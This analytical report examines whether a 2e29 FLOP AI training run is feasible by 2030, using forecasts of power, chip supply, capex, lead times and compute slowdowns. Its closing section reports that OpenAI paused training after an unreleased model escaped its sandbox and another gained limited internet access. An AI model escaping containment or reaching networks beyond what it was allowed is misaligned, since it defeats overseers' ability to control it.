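We can compare the limits by how fast each would let the world's AI computing capacity grow through 2030. AI data centers had roughly 18 to 24 GW in operation at the end of 2025. If they reach 100 GW at the end of 2030, their power will grow by 33 to 41 percent a year. Because chips deliver about 40 percent more computation per watt each year, that growth would support about a 1.9-fold annual increase in computing capacity. Power growth of 60 to 70 percent a year, which most of the forecasts that EPRI compared imply, would support a 2.2- to 2.4-fold increase. Chip makers could supply a 1.9-fold annual increase if packaging expands as slowly as expected for 2026, or 2.5-fold if sales continue at their current pace.

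These ranges are so close that neither power nor chips clearly binds first over the whole period. In late 2026 memory seems to limit the industry as a whole, while power limits particular companies and sites. If memory becomes easier to get after 2027 and chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, power will probably become the tighter limit before 2030, though it may not if packaging becomes scarce again.

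For a single run, which limit binds first matters less than the developer's share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates in *AI in 2030* that the largest runs use about 2.5 percent of the installed total while running. If that total grows 2.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI expects, a six-month run of 2e29 FLOP in 2030 would need about 3 percent, slightly more than the largest runs use today. If it grows 1.9-fold a year, the run would need about 6 to 7 percent, and the developer would have to gain a larger share or give up more of its other work.

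### Later verdicts

In April 2025, Epoch AI again named power as the main obstacle. It projected that if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that Epoch AI expected developers to obtain the chips and the money but was less sure about the power. The estimate is for a single system, so splitting a run among several sites would make the power easier to find.

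*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), is less specific. It says that the recent pace of AI development might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but that current methods may equally reach their limits by then. Its optimistic case is a thousandfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were additional hardware. It estimates that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which multiply to about tenfold a year.

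At those rates, effective compute would increase a thousandfold in about three years, but actual compute would increase only 53-fold. A 53-fold increase over Grok 4 would mean a training run of 2.6e28 FLOP, about an eighth of the 2e29 target. The optimistic case could therefore come true even if a run of 2e29 FLOP remained infeasible.

*AI in 2030*, Epoch AI's report and the most detailed later assessment, concludes that training compute will probably keep growing four- to fivefold a year and that the largest runs will reach about 1e29 FLOP by 2030. This matches the median of the lowest ceiling calculated above, but partly by coincidence, because Epoch AI extends past trends and then looks for reasons they might stop, instead of adding up the supply of each input. The report also relies on much of the same research as Epoch AI's 2024 work, so its conclusion is not independent confirmation.

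Epoch AI has become somewhat more cautious about power. It now expects the largest run to need about 10 GW on current trends, but says that more than a few gigawatts may be too hard to organize by 2030. The 2024 study estimated that a run of 2e29 FLOP would need 6 GW, and at that ratio a run limited to 3 GW would reach 1e29 FLOP. Epoch AI expects developers to use up public text but to find enough other data if either synthetic data or images and video prove useful. It considers all the technical obstacles "surmountable" until 2030 and is most uncertain about whether investors will keep paying for larger runs.

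## Money and lead times: the condition behind the technical answer

Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that someone would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for the chips in a run of 2e29 FLOP. Later estimates are near the low end of that range. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a 2028 training system would cost $140 billion, including buildings and networking. That system would have about 15 million H100-equivalents, close to the 16 million the run needs. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest clusters that year will cost about $200 billion.

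A single run would use up only a small part of the hardware's value. Chips lose about a quarter of their value each year, so six months of training would cost about 13 percent of the purchase price, or $19 billion to $27 billion, plus electricity and the owner's profit. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. A leading developer could probably afford the run. But someone has to buy the hardware first, and will do so only if it seems likely to earn money for years after the run ends. The run therefore depends mostly on investment in the industry as a whole.

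### What the largest companies spend and borrow

Most of the money comes from a few cloud companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 capital expenditure (capex) plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720 billion to $740 billion. In the third quarter they spent $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier and almost as much as in all of 2024. That implies growth of about 1.7-fold a year since 2024. Not all of this spending is for AI, since about a third of Amazon's third-quarter capex went to businesses other than its cloud division.

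Epoch AI estimates that worldwide AI capex will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output or 3 percent of American output. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. The rating agency Moody's and the bank JPMorgan have forecast how much spending will grow (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *Moody's*, 2026), as have the research firm TrendForce (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*) and Bank of America (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026).

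| Forecaster | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Five American cloud companies and CoreWeave | $800 billion | over $1 trillion |
| Bank of America | Large cloud companies | | up to $1.16 trillion |
| JPMorgan | All AI capex | over $700 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| TrendForce | Nine American and Chinese companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |

The forecasts all show growth, but the rates they imply range from about 25 percent at the low end of the Moody's forecast to almost 100 percent for JPMorgan, which expects spending to level off in 2028. The forecasts differ partly because they count different companies.

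The companies can no longer pay for all of this from their own earnings. Moody's compares the $800 billion with the $644 billion of cash, after dividends, that the six companies generated in the year to June. Free cash flow, the cash left from a company's operations after capex, is falling quickly. Fitzgerald puts it at $62 billion for the four largest companies over the past twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion.

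The largest cloud companies borrow to fill the gap. According to *KI-Anleihen*, a German article on AI bonds, the rating agency Fitch counts $277 billion of bonds from the five largest in 2026 up to mid-November, about 36 percent of their expected capex for the year. They sold $108 billion in 2025 and less than $50 billion per year before that. Another count, by the data company LSEG, exceeds $370 billion.

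Bonds are only part of what the companies owe. Moody's finds that the five companies have about $770 billion of debt and $2.8 trillion of other commitments, most of which it does not count as debt, including $1 trillion of data center leases that have not started yet. Meta, for example, is paying for only 20 percent of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which together should cost $41 billion, and will rent the data centers when they are ready.

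So far, higher borrowing costs have hardly affected the largest companies. A long-term bond that Meta sold in November pays 2.2 percentage points more than US government bonds, 0.9 points more than a similar Meta bond in April. Even if all $277 billion of the year's bonds cost 0.9 points more, the extra interest would be $2.5 billion a year, about 0.3 percent of the five companies' capex. Smaller companies are in a weaker position. Bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, have fallen to 75 percent of face value, and at that price a buyer earns almost 13 percent a year in interest.

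Shareholders have also become more demanding. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13 percent of its market value in a day after its third-quarter results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. But Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. For the largest companies, supply still seems to limit spending more than money does.

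Customers eventually have to pay for all this. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. Its compute spending was about to reach $6 billion a quarter, or $24 billion a year, so revenue was almost twice the compute bill. This suggests that Anthropic's customers, not only its investors, are paying for its chips. The cloud companies' growth is weaker evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI are among their largest customers and may be paying them partly with money raised from investors.

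### The argument from the leading developers' share

In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that the leading developers can't keep growing at their present pace for long without dramatic economic change. The argument has these steps:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic increase their computing power about fourfold a year, while the world's grows about threefold.
2. Their share of the world's computing power therefore rises, but it can't rise forever.
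3. Once it stops rising, fourfold growth for them requires fourfold growth for the world.
4. That requires capex to more than double every year, because the computing power a dollar buys improves too slowly to make up the difference.
5. From a starting point of about $1 trillion a year, such growth is possible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

Epoch AI illustrates the second step with a combined share of 20 percent. If the developers grow fourfold and the world threefold, their share increases by a third each year:

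share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The two developers' share of the world's computing capacity doubles in about 2.4 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5, and reaches 80 percent after almost five. Counting from May 2026, that would be early 2031, after the 2030 training run. But the world's capacity has since grown only 2.6-fold in a year. If the two developers still quadruple theirs each year, their share doubles in 1.6 years and reaches 80 percent in the second half of 2029.

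OpenAI's plans come close to the fourfold rate in the first step. It expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts of power capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, and with chips that deliver 40 percent more computation per watt each year, its computing power will grow 3.5-fold a year. Its share of the world's AI power capacity would more than double by the end of 2027 if the worldwide total grows 60 to 70 percent a year.

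The limit in the second step is probably well below 100 percent. Other uses and long contracts tie up many chips, and Chinese companies will not hand theirs to American competitors. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI are also trying to increase their shares. But a developer that earns more from each chip than other users do can pay them to give up their chips, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

In the fourth step, if the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year, fourfold growth in computing power requires spending to grow 4 / 1.35, or about threefold. In 2025, new computing power grew 2.7-fold on about 70 percent more spending, so a dollar bought about 1.6 times as much as the year before. At that rate, fourfold growth would still require spending to grow 2.5-fold. TrendForce estimates that the capex of its nine companies grew 106 percent in 2026, which shows that spending can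 more than double in one year. But it expects only 60 percent growth in 2027, and none of the forecasts above implies growth of 2.5-fold or more.

If capex grew 2.5- to threefold a year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion in 2028 and $16 trillion to $27 trillion in 2030, roughly a seventh to a quarter of present world output. So Epoch AI is right that fourfold growth must end soon after the leading developers' share stops rising, unless the economy changes greatly.

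A run of 2e29 FLOP does not need growth to continue that long. If spending on AI chips rose 60 percent in 2027 and then stayed flat, while a dollar bought 35 percent more computing power each year, sales would grow from the 33 million H100-equivalents projected for 2026 to 71 million in 2027, 96 million in 2028 and 130 million in 2029. The world's total would reach about 350 million, and the run would need 4.6 percent of it. That is 60 to 90 percent of the share OpenAI used for research at the end of 2025, and it would be a smaller part if OpenAI's share keeps growing.

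A collapse in investment would make the run much harder. If spending fell by half in 2028 and stayed at that level, the total would be about 240 million H100-equivalents, and the run would need almost 7 percent of them. A developer with OpenAI's 2025 share would then need almost all of its research chips, or more than it had.

### Could automation pay for it?

The optimistic reply is that AI could be worth far more than it costs. Workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year, somewhat more than half of world output. An AI system that could do a tenth of their work would do $6 trillion worth a year. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI argues that if AI raises productivity across the economy, it will be worth trillions of dollars, enough to justify investing hundreds of billions.

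The reply is plausible if capex stays near today's level. Because chips lose value quickly, an industry that spends $1 trillion a year on them needs to take in more than that each year. A trillion dollars is about 2 percent of what workers earn. If competition forced AI companies to charge a quarter of what the same labor would cost, AI would have to do nearly 7 percent of all paid work.

The reply is much less convincing for continued fourfold growth. To earn back $16 trillion to $27 trillion a year, AI companies would need revenue equal to 27 to 45 percent of all pay worldwide. Even if they could charge as much for AI's work as people are paid for it, AI would have to do that share of the world's work soon after 2030.

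Revenue would also have to grow fast enough to keep investors willing to pay. *AI in 2030* notes that leading developers' revenue had been growing two- to threefold a year and would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if that growth continued. Anthropic has grown faster. If its revenue tripled each year from $45 billion in May 2026, it would reach $1.2 trillion in May 2029, more than any company has ever earned. Moody's does not expect AI to raise economy-wide productivity much in 2027, so investors will probably have to decide on the next round of spending before they see a large gain.

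Some economic models imply that investors should not wait to fund AI. In GATE, for example, the best course is to invest $25 trillion immediately. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) calls this result dubious because real investors do not know whether the returns will come. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centers in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

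### Why lead times matter

Investors who are unsure of the returns can expand in steps. They can pay for a tenfold increase in computing power, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to pay for the next. If the first step is a mistake, they lose about a hundredth of what a thousandfold increase would have cost.

But according to Epoch AI's essay, each step takes longer than the one before because larger investments require things that take longer to build. The table gives the essay's estimates. The last column counts back from a training run that starts in mid-2030 and uses chips sold by the end of 2029.

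| What the developer has to wait for | Investment in compute | Lead time | Latest decision for a 2030 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none | mid-2030 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year | end of 2029 |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years | mid-2028 to mid-2029 |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years | mid-2027 to mid-2028 |
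| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | end of 2027 |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | end of 2024 to end of 2025 |

A new factory approved today will come too late for a 2030 training run. The important decisions still ahead concern large data centers, power plants and factory upgrades, and most fall in 2027 and the first half of 2028. By then, investors will know how well the models of 2026 and 2027 have sold, but not whether people will pay for the models of 2029.

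The essay estimates that lead times probably grow by about a year with each tenfold increase in computing power. In 2025 OpenAI probably used more than $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. The essay projects that longer lead times will delay this until about 2035, because each step has to wait for the results of the previous one and the delays add up. Training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for one or two years longer if developers put a larger share of their chips into them.

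Since then, OpenAI has planned to triple its compute spending from 2025 to 2026, and the largest data centers have gone from empty land to operation in less than two years. The essay acknowledges that lead times can shrink, as when xAI built the first part of Colossus 1 in 122 days, and that a tenfold increase might add only four months. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and better tests might let developers estimate how much a model will earn before they release it.

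Investors have also committed money before seeing results, contrary to the essay's prediction. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. Such contracts let suppliers expand sooner, but they expose buyers to larger losses if demand falls short. They also tie up future supply. According to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, buyers have already reserved almost all AI memory for 2027 and 2028, so a company that decides to invest more in 2027 may not receive more memory until 2029.

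### A slowdown after 2028?

*Slowdown After 2028* predicts what happens when spending on the largest training systems stops growing. It estimates that their computing power increased about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. The cost of a system rose 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. If this growth continues, a system will cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

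The essay calls $140 billion "borderline plausible" but argues that $770 billion probably can't happen unless AI becomes much more capable first. $770 billion is slightly more than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend on everything in 2026. If budgets stop growing at $140 billion, computing power can grow only as fast as the amount a dollar buys, about 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until 2050. By then developers would also have used up the available text, especially if they still trained sparse models.

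The 2030 target is achievable even under this forecast. The $140 billion system could complete a run of 5e28 FLOP in three and a half months with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, it would be twice as fast and could complete 2e29 FLOP in seven months. The slowdown would matter much more for later runs.

Commenters on the essay dispute how strong the slowdown would be. One estimates that chip factories could still increase output 1.3-fold a year, and that computing power per area of silicon could grow 1.2-fold a year. Total computing power would then grow 1.56-fold a year, and another 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. Another commenter expects most of Nvidia's profit margin to disappear by 2030, which could make data centers that use its chips 30 to 60 percent cheaper. But this price drop can happen only once, and the essay's author replies that the largest plausible cut would save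 less than three of the 22 years.

### What slower growth would do to AI abilities

A slowdown in compute would probably slow progress in AI capabilities. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate by how much in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure ability by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

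In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also take compute. If both kinds of compute grow more slowly, the direct gain shrinks and the algorithms improve more slowly too. Because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates in the past, the model implies that

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

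If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halves, the horizon takes twice as long to double. A fall in compute growth from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year would cut that rate by a factor of 3.8, so the horizon would double about every 26 months instead of every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues apply the formula to OpenAI's own 2025 forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI systems would then reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If they had to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of half, the delay would be seven years. Delays are longer for harder tasks because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins.

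The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested it on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but use nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the relation between compute and horizon was close to the predicted straight line, but it flattened slightly for the largest models. If that flattening is real, the delays would be longer, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

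The delays could also be shorter if the model is wrong to assume that compute, rather than researchers' work, limits better algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still reduce horizon growth by about 45 percent. But if AI systems could find better algorithms without more compute, progress might continue at its old pace or accelerate. METR has since measured faster horizon growth, although the public record shows no matching acceleration in training compute. Even if compute growth slows by 2029, a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects that progress will not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

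### Voluntary pauses

A developer with enough money and chips may still stop a training run it considers unsafe. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI paused again in September after another model gained limited internet access, and resumed on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this second pause lasted 11 days.
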